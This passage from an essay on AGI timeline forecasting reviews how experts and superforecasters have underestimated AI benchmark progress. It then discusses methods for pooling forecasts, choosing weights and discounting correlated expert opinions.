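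Contests run by the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt are a more direct test. In 2021, professional superforecasters predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that many thought a score over 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was far above what most of them considered plausible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that experts underestimated progress even more. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the contest's second year, while superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

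Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were good. AI scored slightly below his median forecast on MATH (the 41st percentile of his distribution) and somewhat above it on MMLU (the 66th). Two results can't establish that he is well calibrated, but they suggest that a researcher who forecasts carefully can avoid the usual error.

### Predictions that have come due since

LEAP's panellists started forecasting in 2025 and could learn from these mistakes, but the median panellist was still too cautious. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%.

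The set had only 15 problems, as a commenter on the Institute's post pointed out, so the 14% forecast meant about two problems. The leading models had each solved one when the survey began, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A miss of three problems is less dramatic than reaching a 2030 forecast almost immediately, but it is in the same direction as the earlier misses. Some superforecasters also did better than the median, with a quarter expecting at least 60% by 2030.

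In spring 2026, panellists forecast the length of the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success on METR's tests by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 hours for superforecasters. Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, 18 minutes short of the experts' median with more than seven months of the year left.

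The median expert predicted that AI would handle eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2028. Mythos is about 1.4 doublings in task length short of that. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post by a METR staff member, puts the average pace from 2019 to 2025 at a little under two doublings a year. Even at that older pace, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' date would then be about three years too late, although METR may have trouble measuring this because it is running out of hard enough tasks.

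LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median dates of 2028 from superforecasters and 2030 from experts. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate contest, in which ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting site, beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin far too small to be significant.

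The ForecastBench question remains open because matching the superforecasters' accuracy doesn't count as a win. Good Judgment also notes that many respondents who gave early dates doubted that a win would mean much. The superforecasters' scores date from 2024, AI systems now answer different questions, and so many systems take the test that one could win by luck.

The Millennium Prize question may have produced the largest surprise. The Institute collected the forecasts for *Wave 2* (2025) in August and September 2025. If the median expert's 60% probability were spread evenly over the years to 2040, about 5% would fall before November 2026. By then, both the Riemann Hypothesis and Navier–Stokes had claimed solutions. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) dates the announcement of the AI-generated Navier–Stokes solution to September. If either solution is correct, it came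 much earlier than most of the panel would have guessed.

The AI Impacts surveys contain the longest list of dated predictions about particular tasks. In 2016, researchers gave even odds that AI would outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving a truck by 2027. Translation arrived roughly on schedule, while ChatGPT could write a respectable school essay by the end of 2022. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do several tasks by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch. By early 2026, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, according to Planned Obsolescence, and a payment site is probably easier to build than either.

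Researchers' predictions are hard to grade because the surveys ask when a task will become feasible, which may be well before anyone demonstrates it. An event with a 50% chance of happening by 2028 should also quite often happen before 2026, so an early arrival alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. The tasks that most clearly arrived early involve only text or code, so a forecaster has less reason to correct the researchers' dates for physical work.

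### Forecasters who expected fast progress

Some forecasters with short timelines predicted 2025 AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey whose respondents mostly seem to have been junior AI professionals. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right.

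The same group was less accurate outside the benchmarks. It underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. People with even shorter timelines didn't necessarily do better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says Kokotajlo's worst result was on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, where progress was slower than he predicted.

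The AI Futures Project found a similar error when it graded *AI 2027*. Progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted AI at roughly Amodei's level of "powerful AI" in September 2027, 29 months later. At 65% of the predicted pace, that AI would take about 45 months to arrive, until the end of 2028. This estimate is rough because the scenario expects AI to speed up its own development, and a delay in that feedback could push later events back further.

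The grade also depends on which measures are trustworthy. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's grading said that SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, had become unreliable because models had seen some of the solutions in training. The reader also cited METR's finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the benchmark's tests. Real progress would then be slower than the scores suggest. But the reader thought developers were getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

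Benchmark progress in 2025 was therefore faster than the median researcher expected and slower than *AI 2027* predicted. The forecaster's AGI date of 2032 also lies between theirs, which is mildly reassuring, but she can't infer from one year's benchmark results where in that range AGI will arrive.

### The argument from one-way revision

If experts keep moving their dates earlier, it is tempting to move ahead of them. The argument relies on a rule of probability. For any fixed claim, such as AGI by 2032, a consistent forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have later:

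P(today) = expected value of P(later)

If an outsider can predict how experts will next revise their forecast, the experts haven't fully used what they know, and the outsider can forecast better than they do by making that revision first.

Under this rule, a forecaster should not expect her estimate to change on average, but she can still predict which way it will probably move. Suppose her estimate is 50%, and she thinks next year's news has an 80% chance of raising it to 55% and a 20% chance of lowering it to 30%. The average is still 50%, but she can be fairly sure that her estimate will rise.

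The rule also doesn't apply to median dates. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, which puts the median about six and a half years away. If AGI doesn't arrive this year, the median will still be about six and a half years away next year, so the median date moves a year later. A forecaster could predict this move with 90% confidence and still be perfectly calibrated. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, its median date should tend to move later.

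The date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts surveys should have drifted later, but it moved earlier every time, which counts against the surveys as forecasts. But there have been only three revisions, and if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would move earlier one time in eight. Most of the change also probably comes from one surprise, the sudden success of language models, and respondents may have learned from it.

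Extending the trend gives very different answers depending on the period used. Over the whole period, the forecast date moved about 2.4 years earlier per calendar year. If that continued, the forecast date would equal the current date around 2030. At the slower pace from 2016 to 2022, this would happen in late 2037, and at the pace since 2022, it would happen in 2027.

Metaculus updates its forecasts continuously, and they haven't moved steadily in one direction. Hadshar gives its medians at the end of October 2022 as 2028 for weakly general AI and 2040 for a stricter definition. In late July 2026, Metaculus listed August 2028 and October 2032. The forecast for the stricter definition had moved about eight years earlier, while the one for weakly general AI was still in 2028. The forecast for weakly general AI had moved later between August 2025 and July 2026.

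Someone who noticed the earlier revisions in August 2025 and predicted weakly general AI sooner than Metaculus did would have adjusted in the wrong direction, at least over the next year, because Metaculus's date then moved later. Some drift toward later dates is normal while a question stays open, so the change doesn't mean that Metaculus forecasters became more pessimistic about AI. The question also has peculiar requirements, including skill at Montezuma's Revenge, which a company could ignore while building a much more useful system.

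LEAP offers the cleanest comparison because the same people answered twice. They rated how important AI would be by 2040, first in 2025 and again nine months later, on a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the average expert's rating rose by 0.20 points and the average superforecaster's by 0.39. But 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point. If these revisions were predictable at all, forecasters could have corrected only a small bias.

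Even forecasters who extrapolate from the trend can underestimate progress. On 14 January 2026, a Planned Obsolescence post forecast the length of the longest task that AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40, which already allowed for some acceleration. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, and the forecast was then raised to over 100 hours.

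Revisions in one direction therefore justify correcting an old or slow-to-update forecast for news it clearly doesn't reflect. The researchers gave their 2042 forecast in 2024, so the forecaster has good reason to treat it as too late. To move the date even earlier because AI progress has surprised researchers in the past, she needs evidence that they are still making the same mistake. LEAP's benchmark forecasts provide some evidence, but they are about performance on tests, and the correction to an AGI date could be much smaller.

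### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

The Planned Obsolescence post shows how loosely forecasts of task length and full automation can be connected. Before Opus 4.6, its author gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, which others in the field thought was a bit high. After Opus 4.6, the author's forecast for task length had roughly quadrupled, but the probability of full automation was still about 10%. Research also depends on judgement and creativity, which the author thought had improved less than programming.

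Two people can predict the same benchmark correctly and still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive. Suppose both correctly expect AI to handle eight-hour tasks in early 2027, with the length doubling every four months. One thinks that AI able to do 80-hour tasks could handle projects of any size by dividing them among many copies of itself. The other thinks AI must be able to do tasks that take a person a year, or about 2,000 hours, before it counts as AGI. From early 2027, the first expects AGI in about 13 months and the second in about 32. If the length doubled every seven months instead, the waits would be about 23 and 56 months.

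A third person might agree about the eight hours but think neither threshold matters, because AI will still lack physical skills or the ability to learn on the job. She could reasonably expect AGI in the 2040s. All three would have the same record on METR's tests, so the forecaster can't use that record to choose between their dates.

Underestimating benchmark progress counts against a researcher's late AGI date if that date depended on progress being slow. If a researcher said 2045 because he thought AI wouldn't win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad until the 2030s, he should now give an earlier date, and anyone deferring to him should make that correction if he hasn't. But the surveys mostly collect dates without reasons, so a forecaster using them usually can't tell whether a researcher's 2045 date depended on expectations about mathematics, robots or something else.

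## How to combine one's own forecast with the experts'

A forecaster who accepts that researchers and insiders each know something she doesn't still has to decide how to change her own forecast in response to theirs. The fourth premise of the argument from deference is that there is a defensible way to do this. Most proposals are weighted averages, but they differ in what they average, and the difference matters most if she cares about whether AGI will arrive very soon.

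### Averaging probabilities and averaging odds

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are three people's probabilities of AGI by some date, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1, the pooled probability P is:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

This is exactly right if only one of the three forecasts rests on correct assumptions and each forecast's weight is the probability that it is the correct one. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another. If she thinks they are equally likely to be right, her own probability has to be 5.5%.

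The log-odds pool uses odds instead. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The pool averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability:

log[P/(1 − P)] = w₁ log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + w₂ log[p₂/(1 − p₂)] + w₃ log[p₃/(1 − p₃)]

For the experts who said 10% and 1%, log-odds pooling gives 3.2%. The gap between log-odds and linear pooling grows when one probability is extreme. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of 0.1% and 50%, for which the log-odds pool is about 3% and the linear pool is 25%.

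*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) interprets the log-odds pool as averaging the experts' evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to a person's log-odds, and stronger evidence adds more. The log-odds pool therefore suits experts who have all thought the question through and disagree because they have seen different evidence.

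The log-odds pool also has a convenient property called external Bayesianity. Suppose METR publishes a new result, and everyone agrees on how strongly it favours AGI by 2032. With the log-odds pool, the group gets the same answer whether its members update before or after pooling. With a linear pool, the two answers differ unless the group also changes the weights. If the weights represent how likely each member is to be right, they should change, because the result is also evidence for the views of those who expected it.

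### An example with invented numbers

The forecasts in this table are invented, and all refer to the same milestone. The forecaster's own column gives her independent impression, so that she doesn't count other people's opinions twice. She gives 60% of the weight to her own view, 25% to the researchers' and 15% to the insiders'.

| AGI by the end of | Own view | Researchers | Insiders | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
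| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 5% | 2% | 30% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| 2029 | 25% | 7% | 60% | 25.8% | 22.4% |
| 2032 | 50% | 18% | 80% | 46.5% | 45.7% |
| 2035 | 62% | 30% | 88% | 57.9% | 59.4% |
| 2040 | 75% | 47% | 94% | 70.9% | 73.9% |

Her own median is the end of 2032. If the probability rises evenly between the dates in the table, the linear pool reaches 50% about 11 months later, towards the end of 2033. Deferring therefore lengthens her timeline as measured by the median, but shortens it as measured by the chance of AGI by the end of 2027, which rises from 5% to 8%. The chance that AGI comes after 2040 also rises, from 25% to 29%, so her forecast is wider overall.

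The log-odds pool moves the median by the same 11 months, but hardly changes the chance of AGI by 2027. The researchers' 2% almost cancels the insiders' 30%, because 2% is much further from 5% on the log-odds scale. If the researchers had said 0.1% instead of 2%, the linear pool for 2027 would have fallen only from 8.0% to 7.5%, while the log-odds pool would have fallen from 5.4% to 2.6%. This sensitivity is worrying when the numbers come from surveys, since few respondents think hard about whether they mean 2% or 0.1%.

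A forecast of exactly 0% or 100% is worse still. A single forecast of 0% makes the log-odds pool 0%, however small its weight, and a forecast of 100% likewise makes it 100%. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the AI Impacts survey, the curves for at least a quarter of researchers reach 100% by 2103. A log-odds pool of all the respondents' curves would therefore make full automation by 2103 certain, unless another respondent gave it 0%, in which case the pool would be undefined.

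### How the weights decide the direction

The next table keeps the same invented forecasts and uses the linear pool throughout, but changes the weights.

| Weights (own, researchers, insiders) | Change in median | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance after 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | None | 5% | 25% |
| 60%, 40%, 0% | 39 months later | 4% | 36% |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 11 months later | 8% | 29% |
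| 60%, 19%, 21% | None | 10% | 26% |
| 60%, 15%, 25% | 4 to 5 months earlier | 11% | 24% |
| 60%, 0%, 40% | 19 months earlier | 15% | 17% |

Swapping the weights of the two expert groups is enough to turn a later median into an earlier one. The point at which the median stays put is easy to find. Let s be the insiders' share of the weight that she gives to experts. Her median won't move if the experts' pooled probability for the end of 2032 is the same as hers:

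80s + 18(1 − s) = 50, so s = 0.52

Her median moves earlier if insiders get more than about 52% of the experts' weight, and later if they get less. The total weight she gives experts, whether 5% or 95%, affects only how far it moves, so she can work out the direction without deciding how much to defer to them.

By the same calculation, deference raises her chance of AGI by the end of 2027 if insiders get more than about 11% of the experts' weight. This threshold is much lower because her own 5% is so close to the researchers' 2%. If the insiders' share is between 11% and 52%, deference makes her median later but also raises her chance of AGI by the end of 2027.

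Greenblatt, the commenter who described his forecast both before and after deference, reported this combination of changes in reply to Ord's *Broad Timelines*. He didn't mention a formula, but the linear pool easily reproduces the pattern. With the same weights, the log-odds pool produces almost none of the increase for 2027 and lowers the chance of AGI by 2029 from 25% to 22%.

Greenblatt thought these changes made little difference to him. He also found it hard to separate deference from the rest of his thinking because he had formed his views by talking to a wide range of people. He might therefore struggle to fill in the example's "own view" column.

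### Where both averages mislead

A forecast is calibrated if events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) showed that averaging several calibrated forecasts, known as linear pooling, produces a forecast that is not calibrated because it is too spread out, or underconfident.

For example, suppose two people start at 50%, see entirely separate evidence and both end up at 80%. Each has found evidence that favours the event by 4 to 1, so someone who knew both pieces would have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The linear and log-odds pools both give 80%, because they average evidence that should be added. If the two people had read the same report, 80% would be correct.

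In some cases, every kind of average fails badly. Suppose AGI will arrive by 2032 if a new training method works and enough chips are available, and not otherwise. One insider knows that the method works but thinks there is only a 50% chance of enough chips. Another knows that there will be enough chips but gives the method a 50% chance of working. Both put the chance of AGI by 2032 at 50%, so any average of their forecasts is also 50%, but together they know enough to conclude that AGI will arrive by then. The forecaster would learn far more by asking each of them for their reasons than by averaging their numbers.

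Statisticians sometimes correct an underconfident pooled forecast by moving its odds further from even, which is called extremizing. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling methods on forecasts by about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities, and extremizing the result did better still. Extremizing AGI forecasts is a bad idea unless the experts have mostly separate evidence, but many of them read the same few sources.

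Leaving the linear pool as wide as it is can also make sense. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, reports that the pool's calibration depends on how many forecasts go into it, how overconfident they are and how much their central estimates differ. If the experts' ranges are too narrow, the pool's extra width can partly make up for it. The forecasters in the 2021 benchmark contest gave ranges that were too narrow, and considered what actually happened extremely unlikely. A pool of overconfident AGI forecasts may therefore be better calibrated than any forecast in it.

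One problem with the log-odds pool is that its result depends on how the forecaster divides up the future. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving before 2030, 49% in the 2030s and 50% later, while an insider gives 50%, 49% and 1%. Pooling their forecasts across all three periods with equal weights gives 11%, 78% and 11%. But if the forecaster only asks whether AGI will arrive before 2030, the pool gives 9%. The linear pool gives a 25.5% chance of AGI before 2030 either way.

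The same example shows how strongly the log-odds pool can favour the middle. Neither person gave the 2030s more than a 50% chance, but the pool gives that decade 78% because each person nearly rules out one of the alternatives. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) presents this as a strength, since someone who gives an outcome a very low probability may have good evidence against it. With AGI dates it could just as easily be a weakness. If the insider and the researcher disagree so much because they have incompatible pictures of how AI progress works, combining their forecasts gives a middle date that neither picture supports.

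Some people average the dates instead of the probabilities. If the researchers in the first table reach 50% at the end of 2041, the weighted average of the three medians is about 20 months later than the forecaster's own, compared with 11 months for either pool. The shift is larger because the researchers' date is much further away than the insiders'. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) finds that combining whole distributions this way (median with median, 10th percentile with 10th percentile and so on) gives better calibration than the linear pool, though still not good calibration. A practical drawback for AGI forecasts is that some respondents' medians are centuries away or don't exist.

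The linear pool seems the better default for AGI dates because much of the disagreement is between assumptions that can't all be right. One such disagreement is over whether AI that can do 80-hour tasks could also manage projects of any size. The log-odds pool makes more sense within a group whose members share assumptions but have seen different evidence, such as engineers at several laboratories. The forecaster could use it to combine the engineers' forecasts, then combine the result with everyone else's forecasts in a linear pool.

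### Ord's argument for a broad distribution

Toby Ord's case for broad timelines is close to an argument for the linear pool. In his essay for Forethought, he argues that when experts disagree, a forecaster shouldn't settle on a narrow range of dates, because her peers see things more clearly than she does about half the time. Many of them also come from other fields and have insights and rules of thumb that no single person can judge.

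His other reason is that many experts have broad distributions themselves. He points to 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra (who built the brain-computation model that Karnofsky summarised) and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who previously worked at Epoch AI. All three forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Their medians were very different, but their distributions overlapped a lot and had much the same shape. Ord thinks simply mixing the three distributions would be a reasonable approach.

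For a linear pool, it is possible to say exactly how much disagreement adds to the spread:

variance of the pool = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means

If two equally weighted experts have means of 2030 and 2040, and each has a standard deviation of five years, the pool's variance is 50, half from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement. Its standard deviation is about seven years, only two more than each expert's. If the means were 2030 and 2060, the pool's standard deviation would be nearly 16 years, and most of the spread would come from disagreement.

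Ord says that since 2023 Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. Their disagreement therefore widens the mixture less than it did, but the mixture's width today would also depend on how uncertain each of them is.

Taken literally, Ord's remark about peers would require the forecaster in the example to be far more modest. If she has ten peers who are each as likely to be right as she is, her own view deserves one-eleventh of the weight instead of 60%. She could object that she doesn't know who her peers are, or that the ten have copied one another. But Ord's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact share. If she gives even a quarter of the weight to people who think AGI is decades away, her distribution needs a long tail of late dates.

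Ord's argument from disagreement is less useful for deciding where the median should be. His median of 2038 rests partly on evidence about AI, which he explained in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026. He thinks companies can't keep increasing their computing power as quickly as they have, and that nobody knows how many more abilities AI will lack after it masters the current benchmarks. Someone who found these reasons weak could still accept his argument from disagreement and have an equally broad distribution with a median of 2032.

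In the interview, Ord listed dismissing dissenting experts as one of fourteen mistakes about timelines. A researcher who ignores laboratory staff because they are enthusiasts and an engineer who ignores academics because they are out of touch will both end up with distributions that are too narrow. But a forecaster should widen the distribution only so far, because some of the disagreement comes from people using different definitions of AGI.

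### Where weights could come from

In subjects with many past forecasts, people can estimate the weights. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) does this for forecasts of when a weather event will happen, using pairs of earlier forecasts and outcomes. Combining AGI timelines is a similar problem, except that weather events recur and so provide new outcomes to learn from.

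The same approach can show how much weight a person's own model deserves. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price* (2026) combines a statistical model of Italian football with the forecast implied by betting odds, using whatever weight works best on a separate set of matches. Over the 2,660 matches in the final test, the calibrated model predicted 53.4% of results correctly, close to the market's 54.8% and far better than the 40.6% from base rates. Yet adding the model's forecast to the market's didn't improve the market's score at all, presumably because the odds already reflected all the useful information in the model.

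That result should trouble anyone who gives her own forecast 60% of the weight because she has worked hard on the question and knows a lot about it. A well-informed opinion can add nothing to another that already includes the same information. But she can't run the test for AGI, and no source in the AGI debate is as reliable as a betting market with thousands of past results.

She could use forecasts of smaller milestones instead. Under the linear pool, each person's weight should change in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened:

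new weight ∝ old weight × probability given to the outcome

In the invented example, suppose 2027 ends without AGI. The forecaster gave that outcome a 95% chance, the researchers 98% and the insiders 70%, so the insiders' weight should fall from 15% to about 11% and the other two weights should rise slightly. If skill at predicting benchmarks carried over to AGI, the odds of about three to one from the 2022 tournament would similarly justify tripling the weight of AI experts relative to superforecasters.

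Forecasters can also use scores to learn which pooling decisions matter. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, averaging log-odds was slightly more accurate than averaging probabilities, but giving more weight to recent predictions improved accuracy by about twice as much as changing the formula did. An AGI forecaster can easily apply this by giving surveys from 2023 less weight than those from 2026.

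When there are no scores, people have to rely on judgement. In 2023, for example, eight staff members at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, rated how much they trusted ten published timelines, five from explicit models and five from the judgement of individuals or groups. They estimated how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right, and how likely each individual or group was to be well calibrated on this question.

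Epoch AI combined the model-based forecasts with a linear pool, because the models started from different assumptions. It combined the judgement-based forecasts with a log-odds pool, because they came from people who had already weighed the evidence. The combined models gave a 27% chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2050 and a median of 2089, while the combined judgements gave 57% and a median of 2045. Among the judgements, staff on average gave 40% of the weight to the Samotsvety superforecasters and only 8% to the 2022 survey of AI researchers.

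Individual staff weighted the five models very differently. One person gave 83% to Cotra's brain-computation model and another gave it 14%. Applying their weights to the published probabilities gives a 41% chance by 2050 in one case and 16% in the other. The choice of weights mattered much less for the judgement-based forecasts Epoch AI had chosen, because those forecasts mostly agreed about 2050. All eight sets of weights give between 54% and 59%.

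Epoch AI warned that the models' combined timelines depended even more on the pooling method than on the weights. For the chance by 2050, this isn't true of the two pools described here, which give 29% and 24% with the average weights. The effect of the pooling method is easier to see in dates. One model has a median after the year 3000, so in an average of medians, it would add decades to the result with a weight of just 3%.

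The exercise also shows how hard it is to keep opinions about AI out of the weights. Staff who trusted Cotra's model tended to trust her personal forecast too, and Epoch AI attributes the high ratings for Samotsvety and Metaculus partly to the staff's familiarity with them. Both are sensible reasons for trust, but they mean that anyone using these weights defers to eight people at Epoch AI as much as to the forecasters they rated.

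A forecaster who weights groups equally still has to decide who counts as a group, and that decision effectively sets the weights. If she gives a third each to herself, the researchers and the insiders, her median moves about two months later. If she instead counts OpenAI and Anthropic as separate groups of insiders with the same forecast, and gives a quarter to each of the four groups, her median moves 13 months earlier.

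### Can weights justify any result?

A sceptic might say that this arithmetic is for show. The forecaster knows what the researchers and the insiders think before she decides how much to trust them, so she can pick the date she wants and then find weights that produce it.

A linear pool always lies between the lowest and highest forecasts that go into it, so no weighting of these forecasts could justify a median of 2028 or 2050. If she keeps 60% of the weight for herself, her median has to fall between the middle of 2031 and the spring of 2036. But that 2031–2036 range includes both longer and shorter timelines than she started with, so the sceptic is right on the main point, that choosing the weights afterwards lets her choose whether to lengthen or shorten her timeline.

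Setting the weights before seeing the forecasts would solve the problem, but anyone who follows AI has already seen them. The forecaster could ask a friend who doesn't follow AI to set the weights, after describing each group's knowledge, incentives and record but not when it expects AGI. She could also write down her weights and use them on other questions that the same people have answered, such as next year's benchmark scores. If she trusts insiders on AGI but not on benchmarks, she should be able to explain why, and she should worry if her reason is something like "their benchmark forecasts seemed too high." Keeping the weights fixed for a year, except for changes the scoring rule requires, would make it harder to adjust them whenever an uncomfortable forecast appears.

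Publishing the result for several sets of weights would also be more honest than publishing it for one. Someone who reports that her median is 2033, or anywhere from 2031 to 2036 depending on whom she trusts, gives readers the information they need to disagree with her. The break-even share is useful for the same reason. People can reasonably argue about whether insiders deserve more weight than researchers, even if they are unlikely to agree on whether insiders deserve 15% or 25%.

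The break-even share is only as reliable as the forecasts used to calculate it, though. If a forecaster decides that the researchers' numbers are out of date and raises their probability of AGI by 2032 from 18% to 25%, the break-even share falls from 52% to about 45%. If she gives the two groups equal weight, deference then shortens her timeline instead of lengthening it. Forecasters should therefore update old forecasts before spending much time on the weights.

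## When experts' opinions come from the same sources

A forecaster who hears the same date from ten people has more reason to believe it than if she had heard it from one, but how much more depends on where they got it. The third premise of the argument from deference is that an expert's opinion carries information she hasn't already used. If all ten relied on the same report, or took the date from one another, the second opinion adds little and the tenth almost nothing.

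### How many independent opinions a crowd is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information overlap destroys. Suppose n forecasters are equally reliable, and the errors of any two of them have correlation r. If r is 0 their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1 they always make the same error. The average of their forecasts is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

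n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Each person's error has a part that everyone shares and a part that is theirs alone. If the whole error has variance σ² and a fraction r of that variance is shared, the shared part has variance rσ² and the private part (1 − r)σ². Averaging n forecasts divides the private variance by n, because private errors tend to cancel, but leaves the shared variance unchanged. However many people the forecaster consults, their average can't be more accurate than the average of 1/r independent opinions.

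| Number of forecasters | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.8, going from ten forecasters to a thousand adds only 0.03 of an independent opinion. The 1,580 researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey would be worth about 20 independent opinions at a correlation of 0.05, and between three and four at 0.3. Five laboratory leaders with a correlation of 0.8 would be worth 1.2. The survey has more than 300 times as many people as the group of leaders. But if a typical respondent were as reliable as a typical leader, the survey should get only about 17 times as much weight if its respondents' correlation is 0.05, and less than three times as much if it is 0.3.

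Some evidence suggests that survey respondents share large errors. Their dates for tasks and for occupations were 56 years apart, and whatever in the questions caused that gap must have moved many people in the same direction, so a larger sample wouldn't have corrected the error.

In other fields, correlations between experts are often high. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), cite studies that found correlations of 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information, the average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. But the formula requires the correlation between experts' errors, which isn't the same as the correlation between their forecasts, because experts also agree when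 they are both right, as two good weather forecasters are on most days.

Nobody can calculate r for AGI dates yet, because nobody knows how wrong each forecast is. Nor can r be estimated from the spread of the dates, because a shared error shifts every date by the same amount. If the dates in a group have a standard deviation of five years, the standard deviation of the shared error is a little over three years when r is 0.3 and ten years when r is 0.8. The forecaster can be fairly confident only that r is above zero, because experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI on all four of the results described earlier.

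The formula is more useful for deciding whom to ask next. If she has already consulted ten laboratory engineers whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, an eleventh adds only about 0.003 of an independent opinion. Someone equally reliable whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add a whole opinion, provided she gave that person about 45% of the weight rather than one-eleventh. Even if the outsider's errors were typically twice as large, he would add a quarter of an opinion, still about 90 times as much as the engineer. Broomell and Budescu describe a similar 1978 result by Robin Hogarth, who showed that the best person to add to a group may not be the most accurate one available. A robotics researcher or an economist who studies how firms adopt technology could therefore be worth consulting even if that person knows much less about language models.

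### Relying on the same data

Experts can make the same errors without discussing their forecasts. They usually have much the same information and similar training. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the most important cause of agreement is correlation between the pieces of evidence. Suppose one forecaster looks only at benchmark scores and another only at how long a task AI can complete. If the two measures have a correlation of 0.9, so do the forecasts, apart from random noise in each person's judgement. Consulting a second forecaster who uses a different measure may add very little if both measures rise for the same reasons.

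Many AGI forecasts rely on METR's measurements of task length. The AI Futures Project builds its forecast of the automated coder on them, Greenblatt used them to assess Anthropic's prediction for early 2027, and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, includes METR's graph in his basic argument for his own dates. If the tests made AI look able to handle tasks twice as long as it can, these forecasters wouldn't be far off, because one doubling takes only about four months at the recent pace. An error about the pace would matter much more. If AGI is nine doublings away, it will take three years at four months per doubling but more than five at seven months. If the slower pace turned out to be right, everyone who had assumed the faster one would have predicted AGI 27 months too early, and consulting more forecasters who made the same assumption wouldn't reveal the mistake.

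Experts who use the same dataset can still make different errors, because they may disagree about how well AI will do on ordinary company work or how long a task it must complete before it counts as AGI. A forecaster who has already used METR's data should pay attention to how others get from task length to AGI, but she shouldn't give their views extra weight for having seen the same trend.

### How a deference cascade works

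Agreement is harder to interpret when people can see one another's conclusions. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives an example with two restaurants, A and B. A hundred diners know that A has a 51% chance of being better, and each also has a private tip of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the diner whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner can infer the first one's tip, which cancels out her own, so she goes by the 51% and also chooses A. Since she would have chosen A whatever her tip was, the third diner learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position as she was. All hundred end up in A, although together they had overwhelming evidence for B.

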